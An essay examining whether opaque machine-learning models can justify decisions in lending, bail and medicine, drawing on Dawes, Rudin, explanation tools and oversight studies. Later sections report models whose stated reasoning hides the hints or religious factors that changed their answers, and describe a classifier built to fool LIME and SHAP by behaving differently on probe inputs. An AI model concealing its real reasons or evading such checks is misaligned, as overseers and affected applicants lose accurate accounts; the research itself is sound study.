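Judges released defendants more often if they looked well-groomed, and also if they looked heavy-faced. Release rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least well-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the most and least heavy-faced quarters. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society hadn't known about either pattern. In another experiment, participants acted as judges, using photographs that the researchers had altered at random. They jailed people more often when the person in the photograph looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. This suggests that appearance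 affects jailing decisions, though it doesn't establish what influences real judges.

Now that these features have names, a programmer could hard-code them. A rule that included a score for each defendant's grooming would predict the judges' decisions better, but it would be an absurd way to decide whom to jail. Nobody could assess these considerations until participants put them into words. Almost anybody would now reject them, even though hardly anyone would have thought to put "heavy face" on a list of forbidden considerations.

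It might seem less absurd if unkempt defendants really were more dangerous. The network's score did correlate with rearrest among released defendants. But police choose whom to arrest and may react to the same faces, and no one can know what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Ludwig and Mullainathan calculated that if judges were using the face purely as a sign of risk, the score would have to predict rearrest almost twice as strongly as it did. For the link to be that strong across all defendants, it would have to be nearly five times as strong among those jailed as among those released, which they consider implausible. They tentatively conclude that the judges were mistaken.

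Even if the face had predicted rearrest perfectly, it would be hard to tell a man that he must stay in jail because his face is thin. Predictive success can't show that a consideration is permissible. Robbins would agree, and he could amend his procedure so that researchers test a new consideration and then somebody vets it before a programmer hard-codes it.

But the person who vets it will be judging a consideration that wasn't on anyone's list, which Robbins said couldn't be done. If she can do that in research, it is hard to see why a loan officer with an explanation in front of her never could. The loan officer would probably do it less well, because she would have less time and fewer colleagues to consult, but this practical difficulty doesn't make vetting without a list impossible.

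### When nobody can put the discovery into words

Hard-coding a discovery also requires describing it, and the two names cover only part of what the network had learned. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure can't produce wholly new concepts that humans don't yet understand, because people have to do the naming. They also mention a model that predicts patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians can, using defects that the knee study couldn't isolate.

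People may be able to learn from a model that doesn't explain itself in words. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its internal workings for concepts that seemed to be missing from human play and that another network could learn from examples. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's preferred moves. All four did better on new positions afterwards. Four players is a small sample, and practice could account for some of the improvement. But if the result holds up, the grandmasters gained new tacit knowledge from examples.

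Robbins's reply to the eye-colour case doesn't cover a grandmaster's new feel for a position. A programmer can hard-code an eye colour, but she can't write that feel as a rule. A person or a model can acquire it through training.

A chess player who can't explain a move does no harm, because nobody is owed a reason for it and the game shows whether it was good. Suppose instead that a parole officer had learned from thousands of examples to spot dangerous prisoners, and was usually right, but couldn't say what he was noticing. A prisoner who asked why she must stay in prison would get no answer that she or a judge could assess. On Robbins's view, the decision would be unjustified whether the officer or a neural network made it.

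A parole board that agrees with Robbins has to give up whatever accuracy the officer's skill would have added. To keep using the skill, the board needs a justification, such as the officer's record, that doesn't require naming considerations. Either way, only half of the catch-22 applies here. Robbins is right that nobody can vet a discovery that can't be put into words, but a hand-written rule can't replace it either.

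### Considerations that change sides

A list of acceptable considerations has so far seemed hard to write. If the philosopher Jonathan Dancy is right, nobody could ever finish one. Robbins cites Dancy on the difference between explaining and justifying, but Dancy is better known for this view, particularism, which he defended at length in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004).

Particularism starts from the claim that a reason's force depends on the rest of the case. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue. Likewise, having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from a library. Dancy concludes that moral judgment doesn't depend on having general principles.

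The significance of asthma also depends on the circumstances, although it isn't a moral consideration. Patients with asthma have a low risk of death if doctors rush them to intensive care, and a high risk if they stay at home. Similarly, the missed payment on the loan application normally counts against the applicant, but it shouldn't count at all if the lender's own system rejected her transfer. It might even suggest that she manages money sensibly if she missed it to clear a more expensive debt. The lender could write exceptions for both situations, but those would need their own exceptions, for example if she cleared the expensive debt by borrowing on even worse terms.

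Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people couldn't learn to judge new cases unless the cases had something in common. People learn to use words such as "right" and "fair" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to cases nobody has mentioned, which they could do only by picking up a pattern. This argument may well refute the strongest kind of particularism, but it gives little support to premise 4, because people could pick up a pattern without being able to state it.

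Brad Hooker has objected that people who decided everything case by case would be hard to predict and therefore hard to trust. This point seems stronger for lending and criminal justice, where people need to know in advance roughly how an institution will treat them. It also explains why some lists can be complete. A legislature can decide which facts lenders may not consider, such as race, without claiming that those facts are irrelevant in every imaginable case. A loan officer can then check an explanation against the list of forbidden facts. She can't check relevance against a list, because nobody has the authority to decide which facts bear on repayment.

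If Dancy is even roughly right about relevance, premise 3 has to mean that a person can tell whether a consideration counts in the case before her, given everything else about it. If it required a complete list of relevant considerations, nobody could ever have vetted anything, including other people's decisions. Premise 4 is harder to defend, because even a person who could always tell whether a consideration counts in a given case would have no finished rule to write down.

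A neural network can let one input change the effect of another, so it can treat asthma differently for patients in intensive care if the records include where doctors treated them. But it can only use the facts in its data, and the way it combines them is fixed after training. For this reason, Strandburg calls automated assessment "utterly rule-like" in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*. A model may draw much finer distinctions than a conventional rule and still miss the one that matters in a case unlike any in its data. Nobody can measure in advance how well it will do on such cases, because nobody knows what they will be.

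Institutions have long had ways to cope with rigid rules. Strandburg describes how rule-makers try to imagine what could go wrong with a draft and leave officials some room to depart from the rule. Many American states, for instance, set a blood-alcohol limit above which a driver automatically counts as drunk, and leave courts to assess the evidence below it. Opaque models make both remedies harder. Rule-makers can examine the training data and what the model is trained to predict, but they can't read its logic to look for mistakes. A judge can apply the alcohol limit without knowing the basis for it, but she can't sensibly decide whether to depart from a recommended sentence unless she knows what went into the recommendation.

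The hand-written rules that Robbins prefers are as fixed as a trained network and usually draw cruder distinctions, but an official can read them and see that they make no exception for a payment the lender's own system rejected.

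## Knowing what matters and knowing how much it matters

Suppose a lender manages to finish its list of acceptable considerations. Its loan officers agree that they may consider high debt and a short credit history when deciding on a small loan, and that each counts against an applicant. According to premise 4 of the catch-22, people who know this much can write the rule themselves and don't need a learned model, but whether they can depends on how borrowers behave.

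### The same two considerations in two towns

The lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 10%. (This cut-off makes sense if a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns, because lending to ten people, one of whom defaults, then breaks even.) Two yes-or-no considerations sort applicants into four groups. In this invented example, the lender has one branch in an inland town and another in a port, with these default rates:

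| Applicant has | Inland town | Port |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 2% | 2% |
| High debt only | 6% | 6% |
| Short history only | 8% | 14% |
| Both problems | 30% | 20% |

The officers haven't seen these rates. The simplest rule they can write gives one point for each problem and refuses anyone who reaches some total. In the inland town, a cutoff of two points refuses only the people with both problems, the one group above 10%. A rule fitted to the town's repayment records would make the same decisions, so learning adds nothing there.

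No equal-points rule works in the port. A rule that refuses applicants at two points accepts those who have a short history but not high debt, and 14% of them default. A rule that refuses at one point turns away those who have high debt but not a short history, and 94% of them would repay. The fitted rule for the port is "refuse if the history is short". It leaves out debt, even though debt raises the risk and every officer agreed that it was a good reason to refuse.

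The mistake is fairly expensive. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, a repaid loan earns £100 and a default costs £900. The port branch then earns £12,000 with the fitted rule, but £8,000 if it refuses applicants at either one point or two points.

Officers in both towns have the same list and know that both considerations count against an applicant, but this doesn't determine which lending rule to use. With two yes-or-no considerations, six rules never treat an extra problem as a reason to lend, and giving each consideration equal points can produce four of them. With six considerations, there are 7,828,354 such rules, and equal points can produce eight. Many of the others would be silly or nearly identical, but the officers can't identify those from the list alone.

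### Learning without opacity

Any clerk could apply a simple rule like "refuse if the history is short", but nobody at the lender could have written it with confidence before looking at the repayment records. So a lender may need to learn from data without needing an opaque model. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* notes that people can apply a learned rule by hand.

The port branch's software is now a rule that a programmer can type in, so Robbins could fairly call it hand-written. But the officers already had every acceptable consideration and still needed the data to find out how much each one should count. They will need new data if the port's borrowers change.

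With only two yes-or-no facts, any rule is easy to read because there are only four groups to list. Thirty such facts make more than a billion groups, and a learned model could treat them in ways too complicated to fit on a card. Premise 4 may therefore fail for many real decisions or be nearly true, depending on how much accuracy lenders and doctors lose by guessing the weights or insisting on a rule they can read.

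### Dawes's equal and random weights

Robbins's best evidence comes from psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which experts and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes from the same numbers, and the formulas generally did better. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes reported that later research supported Meehl. He then showed that the formulas often did well even with badly chosen weights.

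Dawes calls a linear formula proper if somebody has chosen its weights to predict the outcome as closely as possible, and improper if the weights come from somewhere else. He and a colleague, Corrigan, built improper formulas for five studies. They put the inputs on a common scale and decided in advance whether each should count for or against the outcome. Then they drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times per study. They also tried making all the weights equal. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 would be perfect:

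| What people predicted | People | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (predicted by Illinois students) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (predicted by Oregon students) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
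| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did at least as well as people in every study, and equal weights did better. Equal weights also beat fitted ones in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. Dawes also fitted formulas to people's predictions to recover the weights they had implicitly used. These weights were, on average, about as good as random ones.

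He explains this by saying that people are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated how severe each case was. Their severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to the features they had coded did predict survival. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

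This sounds like premise 4, which has some mathematical support. Suppose debt and credit history are measured on the same scale, and one score counts debt twice as heavily as credit history while another does the reverse. The two scores correlate at 0.80 even if debt and credit history are uncorrelated, and at 0.93 if debt and credit history correlate at 0.5. Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" for this. Near the best weights, large changes in the weights make little difference to the ranking of applicants, as long as no weight changes sign.

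In small samples, fitted weights also partly reflect accidents in the data. Dawes estimates that a formula needs 15 or 20 cases per input before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal ones. The Illinois studies had 90 students and 10 inputs. The psychiatric study, where fitted weights clearly did better, had 861 patients and 11 inputs. Large lenders have far more records than any of these studies, so the studies where equal weights did better may be weak evidence about them.

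Correlation can also understate how much a lender loses by using an imperfect score. Dawes defends the measure by arguing that most social choices involve picking the best candidates from a group, so ranking is what matters. But the lender in the port has a cut-off and needs to know who is above it. If the four groups are the same size, the port's equal-points score correlates with default 91% as strongly as the true risk does, yet a lender using it loses a third of the profit.

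Simple rules can still outperform experts in finance. Dawes describes a study in which 43 loan officers were given five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which half would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, while a rule using only the ratio of assets to liabilities was right 80% of the time. Any of them could have hard-coded that rule, but they would probably have needed the bankruptcy records to know to ignore the other four ratios.

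Sometimes there is no outcome to fit the weights to. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and the city's policymakers disagreed about how much weight to give its power to stop an attacker, the injuries it might cause to the person shot, and the injuries it might cause to bystanders. The researchers Hammond and Adelman proposed weighting the three equally and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on each. They found one that stopped people more effectively than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure them, and the city adopted it. No data could have settled the weights, because people disagreed about what a police bullet should do. Robbins's preference for rules that people write themselves is much easier to defend in decisions like this.

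### Thousands of extra facts

Dawes's formulas had few inputs, so they don't show whether a complicated model with many more could do much better. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge. They gave 160 teams of researchers data from a long-running study of 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

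The best entries explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. An ordinary regression with four inputs chosen by an expert did only slightly worse. This supports Robbins's view that expert knowledge of the considerations helps a lot. But the regression's weights came from data, so the result supports using a short learned formula rather than a hand-written one.

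In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues made a similar comparison in medicine. They reviewed 71 studies that had used both logistic regression and machine learning to predict patients' diagnoses or outcomes. On average, the two methods did equally well in the comparisons with a low risk of bias, but machine learning did better in those with a high risk, where researchers might, for example, have tested a model on data they had used to build it.

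The review didn't strictly compare opaque models with transparent ones, because its machine learning methods included single decision trees, which people can read. Still, a hospital that wanted a neural network in 2019 could not justify it by citing a general advantage in accuracy. The hospital also could not conclude that its doctors should set the weights themselves, because logistic regression learns its weights from data too.

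### Rudin's case for readable learned models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin defends this middle option. She thinks researchers should fit readable models from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterward. She also thinks that making a model readable often doesn't make it less accurate, at least for records whose entries already mean something, such as age or number of missed payments.

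She also has her own argument that explanation makes an opaque model redundant. An explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original. Her point about a complete explanation is hard to dispute. Unlike Robbins, she would replace the opaque model with another learned model, and doesn't assume that an expert could have written it.

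Experts often struggle to build a scoring rule by hand. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months building a medical score this way, adding and removing variables and rounding the weights, with help from a fitting program. He presumably knew which considerations were relevant, but he spent those months choosing among them and deciding how much each should count.

Rudin also argues that readable models can end up more accurate, because people can use them to find mistakes in the data. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included dispatchers' typed notes and cable accounts from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the methods her team tried differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the team showed readable models to power engineers, whose comments helped it correct the data and drop false assumptions. The engineers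 could check and improve the model even though they could not have replaced it.

### How a program fits a points score

The port branch can show how fitting works. Each applicant's total is a starting value plus points for the conditions she meets, and this formula turns it into a risk of default:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The fitting program looks for the whole-number points, from −10 to 10, that make the following quantity as small as possible:

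average of log(1 + e^(−y × total)) + λ × number of conditions

Here y is 1 for a past borrower who defaulted and −1 for one who repaid. The first term penalizes bad predictions. It is close to zero when the score points strongly to the correct outcome and large when it points strongly to the wrong one. The second term penalizes each condition in the model. Someone at the lender chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy the lender will give up to remove one condition.

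If the port's four groups are the same size and λ is small, the best score starts at −4 and adds 1 point for high debt and 2 for a short history. The predicted risks are about 2%, 5%, 12% and 27%, compared with true rates of 2%, 6%, 14% and 20%. These estimates are rough, but they still put the right people above 10%. Removing debt and refitting the score raises the average penalty by about 0.006, so the program keeps debt when λ is 0.005 but drops it when λ is 0.01, which produces the one-line rule.

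The calculation is easy with two conditions, but with 30 there are more than 10³⁹ ways to assign the points, too many for any computer to try. One shortcut is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its weights, but Rudin says this tends to produce inaccurate scores. RiskSLIM, the program that helped her collaborator, repeatedly rules out large sets of possible scores that can't include the best one. It can find the best score, or one close to it, within minutes for a moderate number of variables.

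People using these methods have produced a three-line rule that matches a commercial recidivism score, and a transparent credit model did as well as opaque ones in a 2018 competition.

### Many models that predict equally well

Rudin's explanation starts from the fact that many different models often predict the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which several people give conflicting accounts of the same events. If there are a great many good models, Rudin argues, some are probably simple. She doesn't claim that the subjects themselves follow simple laws, which would be surprising for so many of them.

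Dawes's flat maximum is essentially the same effect among linear formulas. Rudin extends the idea to models of every kind, so a neural network and a short decision tree might both be in the set of good models for a lender's data.

Many models can predict well without any of them being simple. A neural network with a million parameters, for example, has endless near-copies that predict equally well, and all of them are unreadable. The argument therefore also depends on simple models being spread widely enough among the complicated ones. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that a simple model exists among the good ones if certain assumptions hold, including some about how closely simple models can approximate complicated ones. It doesn't show that these assumptions hold for a particular lender.

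*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives a reason to expect many models to perform about equally well in fields such as lending. Of two borrowers with identical files, one may default because of an illness, and a model given only the files can't distinguish them. In data this noisy, a complicated model easily fits chance patterns that don't recur, so its predictions get worse on new cases. Analysts therefore use simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well.

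When there are several good models, vetting becomes more useful than Robbins allows. Suppose a program finds 50 short scores whose accuracy is nearly identical, and 20 of them use the applicant's postcode. A loan officer who considers the postcode a proxy for race can throw those out and choose among the remaining 30. She doesn't need to know the weights beforehand, and the lender loses almost no accuracy. But the lender may refuse different people depending on which of the 30 it uses. An applicant who would be refused under only half of them could reasonably ask why the lender picked one of those.

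### Photographs have no list of considerations

None of this helps much with photographs, where neural networks clearly perform best. The inputs are pixels, and a single pixel isn't a consideration for or against anything. Premise 4 fails here for the reason Buijsman gave about cats.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that complicated neural networks dominate vision and language, and attributes their advantage there to low noise. The right label for a photograph of a chair is always "chair", so a model can keep improving until it is almost never wrong. The outcome of a loan depends partly on chance, so extra complexity improves predictions less.

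Rudin thinks even image models can be readable. Her colleagues have built networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures. Such a network might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they are based on. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) claims more broadly that readable image models need not lose accuracy even on the hardest benchmarks.

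These networks show which comparisons determined the label, which is better than a heat map that shows only which parts of the image influenced it. They aren't fully transparent, however, because a deep network still computes how similar two heads are, and nobody can tell why it scores one pair as more alike than another. A doctor who used such a model on scans could check the comparisons but not the similarity scores.

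### Opaque models for tables since 2025

The evidence on tables of meaningful facts has changed since Rudin's first paper. In 2025 she still wrote that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. The strongest challenge to that claim is TabPFN, a neural network for tables. Its developers train it in advance, and a user then gives it past cases along with the new ones. It returns predictions in one pass, without fitting any weights to the user's data. It is opaque. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some interpretable structure inside it but describes its processing as a black box.

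TabPFN's developers claimed that it outperformed all previous methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows, and *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025) reports that they supported this with results from more than 50 datasets. In their technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026), they said that models of this type had overtaken boosted trees on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, had been the usual choice for tables. These are the developers' claims about their own product. Boosted trees are also generally opaque, so beating them doesn't show how much worse a readable model would perform.

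*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) is more useful here because it includes a readable baseline, logistic regression. TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than this baseline on all 14 of the paper's loan-default datasets. A result this consistent is unlikely to be luck, and it counts against the idea that complexity never helps with noisy data. The margins could still be small, though. Logistic regression is also a weak representative of transparent models because it gives each input a single weight. An additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records can let the risk rise, level off or fall as an input increases.

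The medical results are mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program. TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher on data about diabetes (0.842 against 0.828), heart disease and breast cancer. It scored lower on two large collections of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792).

*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) notes that early clinical studies found TabPFN equal to or better than logistic regression at ranking patients by risk. As its title indicates, it is less encouraging about calibration. If a model is calibrated, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk have the outcome. A lender with a cut-off needs calibration as well as a good ranking. If a model ranked everybody correctly but doubled their risks, the port branch would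 refuse people whose only risk factor is high debt, because their 6% risk would appear as 12%.

A fair test would compare an opaque model with the best transparent model anyone can fit to the same data. Finding that transparent model takes some work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 transparent methods with one another on 216 datasets. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's properties didn't help much in predicting which method would be. A lender that tries a single transparent model and finds it less accurate than TabPFN hasn't shown that it needs TabPFN.

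Rudin suggests putting the burden of proof on whoever sells or uses the opaque model. Her stricter proposal would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a transparent model performs equally well. The weaker one would only require organizations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the transparent alternatives are. Either rule would make organizations look for a transparent model before claiming that none will do. Regulators would still have to decide how small a difference counts as equal performance. A lender whose applicants default at rates of 14% and 6% on either side of a cut-off may care about differences that an average over thousands of applicants hides.

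## How well people can check a model's reasons in practice

A lender that does need an opaque model still has to justify its refusals. According to premise 2 of the catch-22, the lender must know which considerations the model used so that a person can vet them. In 2019 Robbins granted, for the sake of argument, that researchers could build a model that accurately reports its considerations. He also assumed that a loan officer would notice a bad reason when she read one. Researchers have since found problems with both assumptions.

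### Robbins's translation argument

In 2025 Robbins argued that users of post hoc explanations can't check them against the patterns a model found, just as someone who knows no German can't check a translation of a German sentence. People use machine learning to find patterns they can't put into words, so a list of considerations can only be a translation of the pattern into human terms. Anyone who could understand the pattern well enough to check the translation wouldn't need it.

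Robbins also compares an explanation tool to an outside committee that sees a firm's job applications and who it hired, then guesses the hiring committee's reasons without speaking to its members.

The comparison makes the tools look weaker than they are. LIME can submit a thousand altered applications to the model and record every result. Outsiders who could do that to a hiring committee would learn a lot about what influenced it. A traveller who knows no German can test a phrase book's translation in a similar way, by using it to ask for salt and seeing what arrives. To check an explanation that the applicant's postcode made no difference, the lender can change the postcode and run the application again.

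But such tests only cover changes that somebody thinks to make. Robbins's point about proxies is harder to answer. An officer can reject a refusal if the explanation lists race, and perhaps if it lists a postcode. But a model might also use a combination of inputs that carries information about race without anyone having noticed, and the officer could read an accurate list of those inputs and find nothing wrong with any of them.

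### Does every explanation need another explanation?

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma made a related argument in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), which Buijsman discusses in his 2023 chapter. Suppose a tool produces a heat map or a small decision tree that is meant to show how an opaque model works. The user's only evidence that the output is accurate is the output itself. The tool may have ignored important variables or grouped cases in a misleading way, and she couldn't tell. Before relying on it, she would need an explanation of how it works, which would require another tool, and so on forever.

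One of the two worries Buijsman distinguishes is that nobody can follow how an explanation tool works. There would be a regress if every such tool were opaque, but most aren't. LIME produces a linear formula that anyone can read, and people can calculate SHAP values for a points score by hand. Robbins therefore overstates the problem when he describes these tools as an opaque process on top of an opaque process.

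The other worry is that the tool's account might not match the model. Buijsman replies that some methods correctly describe part of what the model does. For example, a counterfactual explanation might be that the lender would have granted the loan at an income of £45,000. Anyone with access to the model can check this by entering £45,000, which requires no further tool, so the regress stops.

Buijsman's reply seems right, but it doesn't give the loan officer everything she needs. He accepts that these methods don't make the model transparent, and that it is hard to tell how well a linear approximation or a decision tree represents the model. A counterfactual is easy to confirm, but it leaves out most of the factors that counted in the decision.

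### Explanations that conflict or mislead

Correct explanations of the same decision can also differ. SHAP's numbers for the invented points score depended on the choice of reference applicant, so a loan officer checking the refusal might ask about income with one reference applicant but not with the other.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied popular explanation methods to the same predictions and found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had run into such conflicts at work and had no principled way to resolve them. Two conflicting lists of reasons may both be accurate, because the methods measure slightly different things. Still, a lender could pick whichever method tends to produce the most respectable reasons, and an officer who saw only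 that method's lists wouldn't know the lender had done this.

A dishonest lender could go further and build a model that fools LIME and SHAP. Both methods test a model on altered copies of a case, many of which don't resemble any real person (a 19-year-old with a 30-year credit history, for instance). In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish such copies from real records. They then built a classifier that used race to decide real cases but switched to a harmless rule whenever the detector flagged a copy. On records of American defendants, LIME mostly attributed the classifier's decisions to the harmless rule's inputs.

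A regulator could still catch this lender by comparing its decisions on real applicants of different races, because this comparison doesn't depend on the explanations.

### Language models that state their reasons

Language models can generate reasons in ordinary words, and many now produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This may avoid the translation problem if the text includes what actually influenced the answer. Researchers can test this by planting an influence and checking whether that influence appears in the text.

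In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions from two academic tests. They used six kinds of hint, such as a claim that an expert favours a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed account may still be incomplete.

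Both models date from early 2025. Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are publicly available, the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, which always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models weren't reliably better.

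Models also acknowledged some kinds of hints more often than others. They did so 79.4% of the time when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier rate. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledging them, and the model itself may also have changed. These results therefore don't show that models have become more open since 2025.

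How often a model appears to acknowledge a hint depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, a method that relied first on keywords counted 97.3% of cases as acknowledging it. A language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint counted only 53.9%. A model might mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer as though the opinion had played no part. The stricter standard is the relevant one for vetting, because a loan officer needs to know which considerations affected the model's answer.

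The officer may also see only the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. They might instead be leaving out most of their reasoning because the final answer is shorter, but in both cases the officer doesn't see the mention of the hint.

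*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions, which, like most loan applications, contain no planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each answer with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length did better than others, but their stated reasoning still wasn't entirely faithful.

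The closest test to a lender's situation is in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), where seven language models decided on 2,500 invented loan applications. Each comparison used two versions of an application meant to differ in only one respect, such as the applicant's religion. The researchers looked for factors that changed the approval rate but appeared among the model's stated reasons in at most 30% of the cases where its decision flipped.

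Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than other applicants. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where religion had changed the decision. In one case, the model refused a man because of his debt-to-income ratio. After the researchers changed a sentence about his religion, it approved him and wrote that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Five of the seven models also favoured women, by between 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points, usually without citing gender.

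A loan officer who reviewed the man's refusal would have read about his debt, which is an acceptable reason to refuse a loan. Debt probably counted against him, and religion may have decided a case that was already close. She would have had to see both versions of the application to notice any effect of religion.

People can check a model without relying on its stated reasons by changing one fact in an input and comparing the outputs. However, Arcuschin and colleagues used another language model to suggest factors to test, so they could find only the influences that model suggested. Changing one fact can also change others by accident, and they discarded 42% of the candidate factors after checking for this.

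### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

A lender can solve the problem of disclosure by using a transparent model, but disclosure is not the only problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, tested whether people are better at catching a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see the model's weights, and the rest saw only its inputs and its estimate.

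People who could see the weights of the two-fact model predicted its output better than people who couldn't, but they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, they were worse at correcting it. The researchers think the extra information may have distracted people from noticing how unusual the apartment was.

Other explanations haven't helped much either. In the studies Buijsman (2026) reviewed, showing people the most important inputs or a counterfactual improved their decisions little or not at all. Robbins cites an experiment by Moreira Cunha and Barbosa (2024) in which the participants had advanced training in mathematics and machine learning. SHAP explanations still confused them and didn't improve their classifications.

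Buijsman notes that participants in such studies usually can't predict the system's outputs better after seeing the explanations. He infers that the explanations didn't make the systems understandable, so the studies reveal little about what people could do if they did understand. The apartment experiment is evidence against this, because its participants could predict the two-fact model's outputs and were still no better at correcting them. It is only one task, and its participants weren't professional valuers, but understanding a model evidently doesn't guarantee noticing its errors.

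People also have to keep paying attention. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. As Buijsman reports, recruiters with a system that was 85% accurate did worse overall than those with one that was 75% accurate. The recruiters with the more accurate system spent less time on the task and clicked on less of the material. Experience helped recruiters who had the less accurate system but made those with the more accurate one do worse.

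Dell'Acqua's result is a problem for premise 2, even though he varied the accuracy of the systems and didn't compare explanations. Lenders would turn to an opaque model because it is very accurate, and an officer who repeatedly finds it right has less reason to read each explanation carefully. Training may not fix this. In an experiment with 758 management consultants that Buijsman also describes, those who used GPT-4 on a business problem it handled badly did worse than colleagues without it. The drop was 29% for consultants who had been briefly trained to use it and 16% for those who hadn't.

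People can also trust a model too little. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked participants to spot deceptive hotel reviews, with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. When the system disagreed with them, participants kept their first answer 72% of the time. Their accuracy was 53.9%, slightly below the 55.5% accuracy of people who had no advice.

Some explanations do help people avoid relying on a model when it is wrong. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with suggestions from an AI system. People were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easier to check, for example by highlighting the route. Buijsman cites a 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues with a similar result for explanations designed around the task. In an experiment by Spatola (2024), people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot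 that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept doing so after it became less accurate.

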